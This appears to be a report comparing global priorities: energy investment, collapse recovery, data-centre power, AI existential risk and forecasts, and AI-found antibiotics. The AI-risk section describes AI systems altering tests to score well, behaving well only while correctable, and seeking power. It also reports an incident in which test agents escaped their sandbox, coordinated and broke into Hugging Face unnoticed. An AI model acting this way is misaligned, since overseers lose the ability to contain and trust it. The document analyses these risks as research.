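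The pace of electrification affects both the climate and exposure to the next oil shock. Electricity met 23% of global final energy demand in 2025. By 2035 it would meet 29% under stated policies, or 35% on the IEA's path to net-zero emissions by 2050. The IEA's path would require investment in electrification to nearly triple, to about $800bn a year. Existing and announced policies point to warming of 2.5–2.9°C. There is easily enough coal, oil and gas to cause that much warming, so fuel scarcity won't prevent it.

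Energy as a whole is not neglected. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) expects the world to invest $3.4 trillion in 2026. The largest items include:

| Area | Investment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electricity grids | nearly $550bn |
| Oil | under $500bn |
| Solar power | $365bn |
| Energy efficiency | about $350bn |
| Natural gas | $330bn |
| Coal | $180bn |
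| Battery storage | over $100bn |
| Nuclear power | over $80bn |

Total energy investment is roughly 2,000 times what governments and charities spend on research into antibiotic resistance. But most of this money comes from companies and households that expect a return, and little of it goes to people too poor to pay. The $28bn a year needed for universal electricity and clean cooking would equal 0.8% of the total. A donor would therefore add almost nothing to total energy investment but could still help reduce energy poverty.

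### Rebuilding after a collapse

Researchers who study the worst disasters pay little attention to energy scarcity. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, started with 3,437 documents and found ten clusters of research, none of them about energy. A list of global threats by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* also omits it. This neglect does not mean the risk is small, and there is one argument that energy scarcity could end humanity's long-term prospects.

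In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom used the word "crunch" for an outcome in which people survive but can never develop much further. In one example, a disaster such as a nuclear war destroys industry, and the survivors need fuel to rebuild it. Industrial society has already burned the coal near the surface and the oil that flowed from shallow wells, and the survivors no longer have the machinery to reach deeper deposits. Humanity might then remain at a pre-industrial level until it died out.

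The survivors would, however, have some advantages over their ancestors. The ruins would contain billions of tonnes of refined metal. Melting scrap aluminium takes only about 5% of the energy needed to produce the metal from ore, and melting scrap steel also takes much less energy than making new steel from ore. Plenty of coal would remain, some of it in open pits. North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming, produces roughly as much coal each year as all of Britain did in 1850.

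Wood could replace some of the coal. Brazilian companies still smelt iron with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. Suppose a hectare of plantation yields 10 tonnes of dry wood a year, enough to make 2.5 tonnes of charcoal, and each tonne of iron takes a tonne of charcoal. Producing 10 million tonnes of iron a year, a little less than the world produced in 1870, would then require 4 million hectares, about the area of Switzerland. Today's output is more than a hundred times larger and would need far too much land, but a recovering society would not have to match it.

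Rivers could provide electricity without fuel. From 1905, the company Norsk Hydro used Norwegian hydropower to make nitrogen fertiliser from air. Bostrom conceded that surviving records of our technology would make recovery easier. People who knew that germs cause disease and that a magnet moving past a wire produces a current could skip centuries of trial and error.

None of these replies is conclusive. Steel rusts, dams need maintenance, and people struggling to find food may not maintain libraries. Nobody has rebuilt an industrial economy from ruins without outside help. The open-pit coal will also run out if mining continues, and William MacAskill has argued that this is a reason to leave some in the ground. Recovery might take centuries longer without easy fuel, but a delay is not an existential catastrophe unless something makes it permanent.

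The argument also requires several things to go wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that civilisation collapses this century, a 10% chance that survivors then never recover, and that a lack of fuel would cause a fifth of those failures to recover. Fuel depletion would then add 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.2, or one chance in 1,000, to existential risk. Preventing the collapse would remove five times as much risk and would also save the people who would have died in it.

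### Scarcity as a cause of war

Energy scarcity could also matter as a risk factor if it led powerful countries to fight. Toby Ord suggests a way to estimate such indirect effects in *The Precipice*, in a passage that a commenter quotes in Eevee's forum thread *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?* (2022). He asks how much of the total risk would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not go to war over the next hundred years. His guess is a tenth of his one-in-six total:

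1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points

War between great powers contributes more to existential risk than most of the direct risks Ord examines, even if the war itself would leave survivors. For example, it might lead to the use of engineered diseases or make governments more willing to take chances with dangerous technology. Ord admits that a precise estimate is impossible, but he is confident that great-power war contributes more than all natural risks combined.

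We can extend Ord's method to energy by asking how much of the one-in-60 danger from great-power war would disappear if every country had plentiful, secure energy. If the answer is 5%, energy scarcity contributes one chance in 1,200 (1/60 × 1/20) through war. At 1% it contributes one in 6,000, and at 20% one in 300. Even the lowest of these figures exceeds his estimate of one in 10,000 for all natural risks this century.

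The strongest historical example is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. That December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But the embargo was a response to Japanese conquests in Asia. The political scientist Emily Meierding studied a century of conflicts and concluded that countries very rarely fight simply to take oil, partly because invaders struggle to keep damaged wells running among a hostile population. In 2026, war was the main cause of the scarcity, and the shortage has not so far led the great powers to fight each other. An estimate of 20% therefore seems too high, and even 5% may be.

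Such estimates also overlap. If a war leads one side to release an engineered disease, preventing either the war or the disease would prevent the catastrophe. An analyst who attributes the full risk to each and adds the two counts it twice. The choice of factor is also somewhat arbitrary. A commenter in the same thread, michaelchen, points out that one could define society's failure to take existential risks seriously as a risk factor, and that it might be as large as all the direct risks combined. A risk factor is therefore useful for setting priorities only if someone can change it at a known cost.

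### Electricity for AI

AI may help engineers design better batteries and run grids, but it also uses a growing amount of electricity. The IEA estimates that data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Its earlier projections for 2030 were 945–950 TWh. The *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises this to about 1,000 TWh and attributes three quarters of the increase to facilities built for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

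Data centres used 1.7% of the world's 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025. As António Guterres said, they use more than most nations do, but most nations use little electricity. The IEA expects world consumption to reach 30,700 TWh in 2027. If it then grows by 3.5% a year, it will be about 34,000 TWh in 2030, and data centres will account for about 3% of it. They would account for roughly a tenth of the growth between 2025 and 2030. New solar output alone could meet their extra demand, since the IEA expects solar generation to rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, more than data centre consumption is likely to rise in those five years.

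Local grids are under much greater strain, because companies build data centres close together and want power quickly. Planned capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand those grids can support, though the IEA does not expect companies to build all of it. The agency tracks 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years. Once complete, they could draw about 50 gigawatts, comparable to Great Britain's demand.

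The effect of data centres on household bills depends on who pays for new equipment. The IEA finds no consistent link so far between data centres and higher electricity prices. A large new customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of a grid that has spare capacity. If the grid needs new lines and power stations, other customers may pay more unless regulators charge the data centre for that equipment.

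AI is more likely to limit poor countries' access to electricity by competing for equipment than by using power that they would otherwise receive. A household of five could run lights, phones, a fan and an efficient refrigerator on about 500 kilowatt-hours a year. Supplying every household without power at that level, 655 million people in all, would take about 65 TWh a year, around a seventh of what data centres used in 2025. But closing a data centre in Virginia would not power a house in Niger, which lacks the wires, equipment and money to use the electricity. Orders for new gas-fired power plants reached a 25-year high in 2025, partly because of data centres, and the IEA finds that demand from the United States and the Middle East has left fewer turbines for the rest of the world.

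## The danger from AI

AI has killed far fewer people than resistant infections or cooking smoke. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite a database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes, biased hiring decisions and leaks of personal data. None of these threatened humanity, so the case for ranking AI as the most urgent risk depends on disasters that have not happened.

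AI disasters are easier to assess if we break them into steps. If every step has to occur, we can find the chance of the disaster by multiplying the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. For example, if each of five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five occurring is only about 33%. Listing the steps also shows which ones have evidence behind them. Three possible routes to an existential catastrophe are biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and a permanent concentration of power.

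### Biological weapons

For AI to help someone cause extinction with a disease, all of the following would have to happen:

1. Someone wants to kill most or all of humanity.
2. AI gives them an ability that they could not have got from books, websites or colleagues.
3. They produce a disease far more dangerous than natural ones.
4. They release it before anybody stops them.
5. It kills nearly everyone, despite quarantine and medicine.

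The motive has precedents. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts failed, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas instead.

If lack of skill is the main obstacle, AI might remove it. Hong and colleagues tested this in a trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main set of tasks, not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, though chance could explain that too.

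This is only mildly reassuring. Just nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. AI companies have since released more capable models. The trial also left out trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they are better able to carry out its suggestions.

The later steps are mostly conjecture. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Killing everyone is also much harder than starting a pandemic, because some people live in remote places and others would isolate themselves. An attacker who overcame the earlier obstacles would therefore be far more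 likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction.

### Loss of control

Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding the results they want, rather than by writing out the rules the systems follow. A system may learn to get the reward in a way they did not intend. For example, a program that earns points for passing tests may learn to alter the tests. Grey and Segerie call this *specification gaming*, and it already happens. A worse possibility is that a capable system behaves well while people can correct it, then pursues other goals once they can't. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so such a system might try to gain power whatever its goal was.

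In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table gives his six steps, each conditional on those above it. Hadshar reproduces the first four in a summary of AI forecasts.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | Rapid progress, especially in software and mathematics |
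| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Companies already sell AI that acts for its users |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that merely looks safe enough to use | 40% | Specification gaming, though better training may fix it |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | Unauthorised hacking on a far smaller scale |
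| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | None |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement about values |

Carlsmith's six estimates multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his total to over 10%. Small changes to the estimates make a large difference to the total. The 5% would fall to 1.3% if every estimate were a fifth lower, and rise to 29% if every estimate were halfway between his figure and 100%.

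In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent research group, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the agents coordinated to reach the open internet, and the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

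The incident is good evidence that agents can cross boundaries and work together in ways their developers neither intended nor noticed, but much weaker evidence that they could take over. The test rewarded hacking, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, which has little to do with gaining lasting power. OpenAI also contained the agents once it identified them. A takeover would require a system that people could not contain even after noticing it, and nobody has observed such a system.

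### A lasting concentration of power

AI could also cause an existential catastrophe while doing exactly what its owners tell it. The steps might be:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work for which rulers now need other people, including soldiers, police and officials.
2. A small group controls the most capable systems.
3. The group uses them to seize power, or to escape elections and courts.
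4. It defeats every later challenge, at home and abroad, for as long as humanity lasts.

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to help. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops refused to storm the parliament. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that strikes, consumer choice and voting restrain the powerful only while economies and states need human labour and consent. As AI replaces people, these restraints may weaken.

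Partial evidence supports the early steps. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and governments already use AI for surveillance. But AI cannot yet replace an army or a civil service, and the idea that an AI-backed dictatorship would be permanent is pure conjecture. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, supporters defected or foreign armies won. Obedient AI might prevent defection and keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, but it would not remove foreign rivals with AI of their own.

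This route also requires AI that reliably obeys whoever controls it. Research that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce the danger of losing control of it but make a permanent dictatorship easier, unless somebody also limits what owners can order it to do.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most careful attempt to quantify these dangers ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, recruited 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, discussed their forecasts in teams, and could win money for persuading others. The table shows the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that over 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

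| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, about twice the chance they gave AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of the chance they gave AI. Dividing their medians suggests that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and about one in 80 catastrophes from engineered diseases, which they assessed in a later survey. A likely reason is that hostile AI could keep deliberately acting against survivors, which bombs and viruses can't do.

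Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. They suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The format may also have contributed. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for written replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

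Much of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters seems to be about when AI might become dangerous. Only some of the tournament's participants answered a follow-up survey. In the tournament, this group's median forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 2% for experts and 0.225% for superforecasters, a ninefold gap. In the survey, they forecast extinction on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The figures were then 6% and 1% for extinction by 2100, and 7% and 3% for extinction by 2200, by which point most of the ninefold gap had gone. The comparison is rough because the survey questions covered extinction from any cause.

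### More recent estimates

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated AI risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for concentration of power.

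These numbers are far higher than the tournament's 0.01–0.35% for 2030, but "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, over $100bn in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina alone cost over $100bn. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures are compatible. We also can't add the Delphi percentages together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

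The experts thought cost-effective precautions would reduce the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks to 12% each, and for concentration of power to 11%. This suggests they consider the problem fairly tractable. Saeri and colleagues warn, however, that the larger figures may have fallen furthest partly because they had more room to fall.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much broader set of researchers since 2016. It asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is closer to this report's definition of existential catastrophe than the tournament's extinction question is. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts published these results only in September 2026.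 It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

Other groups give lower figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points.

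Some people inside the field are much more worried. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at over 10%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers want to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

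### Why the numbers are hard to check

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. This works for elections but not for extinction, which happens at most once. Even surviving to 2100 would be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Someone who gave extinction a 0.38% chance would have given survival 99.62%, and someone who said 3% would have given it 97%. Survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

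One alternative is to check who did well on questions that have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 such questions from its tournament. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. The two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

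The tournament also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast, in the hope that this skill would indicate good judgement. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the best fifth of experts put it at 0.24%. But the expert group contained only five people. Superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting each other's forecasts, and many of them had spent years discussing forecasts together.

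The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. Specialists are probably less suggestible, though nobody has established by how much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for asking about extinction in a way that promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned three versions of the question in 2023, and that all gave medians of 5% or 10%. This shows that small changes of wording don't change the answers much, but all three versions asked about AI ending or ruining humanity's future.

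Risk estimates also depend on who is asked. At the Harvard talk described by Kestin and Soares, the median listener put the risk at about 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long emphasised AI risk. Selection may also lower estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, finds that AI experts who know least about safety research worry least. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

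In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it.

### When it might happen

Forecasts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) differ partly because people define it differently. The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years. The group's members are less certain about the timing than the title suggests. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that AI far beyond human ability would arrive between 2027 and 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave the same chance for 2028 to 2165.

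The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the institute's demanding definition, an AGI system must beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that his company's latest model might already mark the start of the AGI era.

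The panel also forecast METR's measure of AI progress, which is the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In May 2026, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes, up from an hour and a half for the best model in April.

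In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague estimated that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours about six months after the Mythos result, and a month of full-time work around the middle of 2028. The expert panel's forecast therefore implies a sharp slowdown. Progress may slow that much, and software tasks with clear answers are easier for AI than most jobs, but the panel's dates look late if the trend continues.

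A small change in a survey question can shift forecasts about AI by decades. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when they were asked about automating every occupation. The first date is 19 years earlier than in the 2016 survey, when it was 2061. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, all five types of expert it reviewed now expect AGI sooner than they did before, but none of them is especially reliable. AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, so it is uncertain whether there will be much time to prepare.

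### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' best argument is that the final steps lack a testable mechanism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be possible to disprove, or they resemble religious arguments. Saying that a superintelligence would find a way is not enough, because it would still need laboratories, materials and repeated experiments, all of which people could notice and interrupt. Participants in the 2022 tournament added that killing people in remote places would be very costly and that AI would help defenders as well as attackers.

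A broader argument is that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt, as it did to earlier technologies. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

Nobody can safely test a prediction of extinction, but we can test the steps that would lead to it. Safety researchers predicted that trained systems would find unintended and harmful ways to score well, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a clear example. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project points out that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a sufficiently capable system might trick a scientist into doing dangerous work. Nate Soares suggests that such a system could use an automated laboratory instead.

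These replies make a takeover easier to imagine, but they do not answer Xing's objection that the biology itself would probably fail. The sceptics therefore seem right that extinction is much less likely than some serious loss of control. But to dismiss the danger altogether, they need great confidence about unprecedented events. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other estimates can get a total below 0.1% only by assuming a less than 0.8% chance that humanity permanently loses power once AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Low estimates for the earlier steps could also lower the total, but the evidence for those steps has grown since 2021.

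### Spending on AI and on its safety

Nobody has a complete figure for spending on AI safety. The researcher Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working on it full time in 2025, including staff at AI companies. If each costs $300,000 a year, the total is about $330m. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to invest about $725bn in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI. That is about 2,200 times as much. If safety spending is actually $1bn, the ratio is still over 700.

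The neglectedness term should use the safety budget itself rather than its ratio to industry spending, which does not show how much safety work is worth funding. Data centres cost far more than researchers, so a field can be adequately funded while being tiny beside the industry it studies. The safety budget is hard to define, however. Companies pay many engineers to make AI follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This work may reduce the risk, but few of those engineers would be counted as safety researchers.

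Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the odds but thought more effort on AI was worthwhile. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, the organisers asked how to divide $50bn in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Experts still put AI first, but superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests the superforecasters considered AI underfunded at the margin, even though they thought it should receive less than nuclear risk in total.

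## AI as a tool for other problems

Most people know AI as a tool, and some conclude that it doesn't belong on a list of problems at all, although some forecasters rank it among existential risks.

A patient with a resistant infection needs a drug that works, whether a neural network or a chemist found it. Human needs define a problem, and a tool is valuable only if it helps meet them. AI as a tool therefore doesn't belong in a ranking of global priorities, just as microscopes aren't ranked beside tuberculosis. It makes sense to choose a problem, find out what is delaying the solution, and fund whatever removes that obstacle. Often the delay comes from a lack of something AI can't supply, so better AI wouldn't shorten it. The drug company Achaogen had a working antibiotic and still went bankrupt, and a village without electricity needs wires and somebody to pay for them.

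The point about needs is hard to dispute, but it is not enough to support the argument, because a tool that helps with many problems can deserve more money than any one of them. A donor who funded better microscopes in 1850, for example, would have helped later doctors with tuberculosis, cholera and plague. The argument therefore depends on its claim about obstacles, which is factual and may be true of one problem and false of another.

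### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, provide the fullest basis for this view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and predicts that its largest effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They mainly reject treating AI as a separate species with a future of its own.

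Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers improve a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. The last stage is the slowest. In a July 2026 keynote, published on AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gives the example of factories that replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged their buildings around small motors and retrained their workers.

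The keynote also explains why AI has not replaced programmers, although it writes code well. Writing and correcting code was only about a third of their work, and they still have to find out what customers need, check the result and take responsibility for it. Reliability is another obstacle. If an AI agent succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks, but an agent with the same success rate that fails unpredictably is nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose dramatically over about two years of new models, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

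In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technology has already sped up whatever was easy to speed up. The processes that are still slow tend to be held back by legal or political obstacles. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

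Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that they had neglected the possibility of AI improving itself. They answered that a better design would not remove the main obstacles, which lie outside the software. But they accept in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines their related claim that each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely adopted the previous one. It mentions the counterargument that a system with superhuman coding ability might have acquired general skills, and could then get better at other work without much feedback from the world.

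*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, makes the simpler objection that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. This seems right. The history of electricity is good evidence that organisations change slowly, but AI might help managers redesign the factory, which electric motors could not do. "Decades" is therefore a reasonable guess for AI like today's, but a much weaker one for AI that can do most of what a manager or an engineer does.

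### Antibiotics found with AI

To train a model to identify antibacterial molecules, researchers grow bacteria in thousands of tiny wells, add a different compound to each, and record which compounds stop the growth. The model receives each molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as lines. It starts with a few numbers for each atom and bond and updates them over several rounds using the numbers of their neighbours, so that they come to reflect the surrounding structure. The model then combines these numbers into one description of the molecule and calculates the probability that the molecule stops bacterial growth. Training adjusts the calculation until its predictions fit the laboratory results.

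The trained model can score millions of untested molecules. Earlier programs relied on features that chemists chose by hand. According to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (2026), those programs often failed on unfamiliar structures, which are the most valuable against resistant bacteria.

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a machine-learning model on 2,335 compounds they had tested on *E. coli*. They then used it to rank a library of 6,111 existing drugs and abandoned candidates, according to *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design*. One high-ranking compound, which they named halicin, was a former diabetes candidate that looked unlike any known antibiotic. It disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which the cell needs for energy. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance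 in Pediatrics* reports that halicin cured infections in mice, including one with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resisted every standard drug. In a separate search of 107 million molecules, the team found eight more antibacterial compounds, two of them powerful against a wide range of bacteria, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*.

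Stokes moved to McMaster University in Canada, where his group used the same method to find the antibiotic abaucin in 2023. They trained a new model on about 7,500 compounds tested on *A. baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. Abaucin kills that species and hardly any other, so it has the advantage of sparing the patient's gut bacteria and not selecting for resistance in them. It controlled wound infections in mice.

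Both searches could find only molecules already in a catalogue. In 2025 James Collins's group at MIT used generative models, which propose new molecules, and filtered the proposals with models that predict activity and toxicity. For gonorrhoea, they began with a promising chemical fragment and generated millions of molecules that contained it. For MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*, they generated molecules without a starting fragment. The best compounds, NG1 and DN1, worked in mice.

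| Compound | Molecules ranked or designed | Tested in the laboratory | Stopped bacterial growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin (2020) | 6,111 | 99 | 51 |
| Abaucin (2023) | 6,680 | 240 | 9 |
| NG1 (2025) | about 7 million | 2 | 1 |
| DN1 (2025) | over 29 million | 22 | 6 |

A computer can design far more molecules than chemists can make. In the NG1 project, the team picked about 80 of the seven million designs to make, and chemists managed to produce two. The search that found halicin had a success rate of just over half, but that figure is inflated because the library also contained easily recognised relatives of known antibiotics.

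Stokes's group used AI to work out how enterololin, a compound it described in October 2025, kills bacteria. The group had found the compound in an ordinary laboratory screen. It kills a family of gut bacteria that can worsen Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and leaves most others alone. A model predicted in under two minutes which bacterial protein the compound attacks. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction within six months, for about $60,000. Stokes said such studies usually take up to two years and cost about $2m.

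None of these compounds is known to have entered a human trial by late 2026, more than six years after the discovery of halicin. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* (2026) lists halicin among candidates with clinical confirmation, which overstates the evidence, since it comes from lab dishes and mice. A compound that heals a mouse may still damage human kidneys or break down before it reaches an infected lung. Enterololin's developers hoped in 2025 to begin human trials within about three years. By comparison, zosurabalpin, a new type of drug against the same species as abaucin, came from a conventional screen at Roche, which announced in 2025 that it would take the drug into the last stage of trials.

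AI has made the search for antibiotics cheaper and wider, but the search was only one obstacle. Any successful drug that comes from it will enter a market where good antibiotics lose money. Better care could also save far more lives than new drugs.

AI may do more good by helping doctors choose sooner among existing drugs, since laboratory tests can take days. Many hospitals already identify bacterial species with a mass spectrometer, a machine that weighs molecules from a sample. In 2022 Caroline Weis and colleagues trained a model on more than 300,000 of these measurements from Swiss laboratories to predict resistance as well, about a day sooner than the usual test. They reviewed 63 past cases and judged that the model would have changed treatment in nine and improved it in eight of the nine. The sample is small, and the hospitals with the worst resistance often lack the machine. But slow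 testing is a real obstacle to treatment, so AI can speed up some important steps.

### What AI can do for energy

Grid operators have to match the supply of electricity to demand at every moment, and wind and solar power make supply harder to predict. Better forecasts let operators keep fewer fossil-fuel plants running in reserve. In 2019 Google's AI company DeepMind reported that, by its own figures, forecasting the output of Google's wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by about 20%, because buyers pay more for power that arrives on schedule. AI weather models have since spread beyond technology companies, and in 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics-based model.

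AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. Lines sag and become unsafe when they overheat, so operators set limits that are safe on a hot, still day. With sensors and a model that estimates each line's temperature, they can send more power on cool or windy days. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that such methods could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide without the long wait for new lines.

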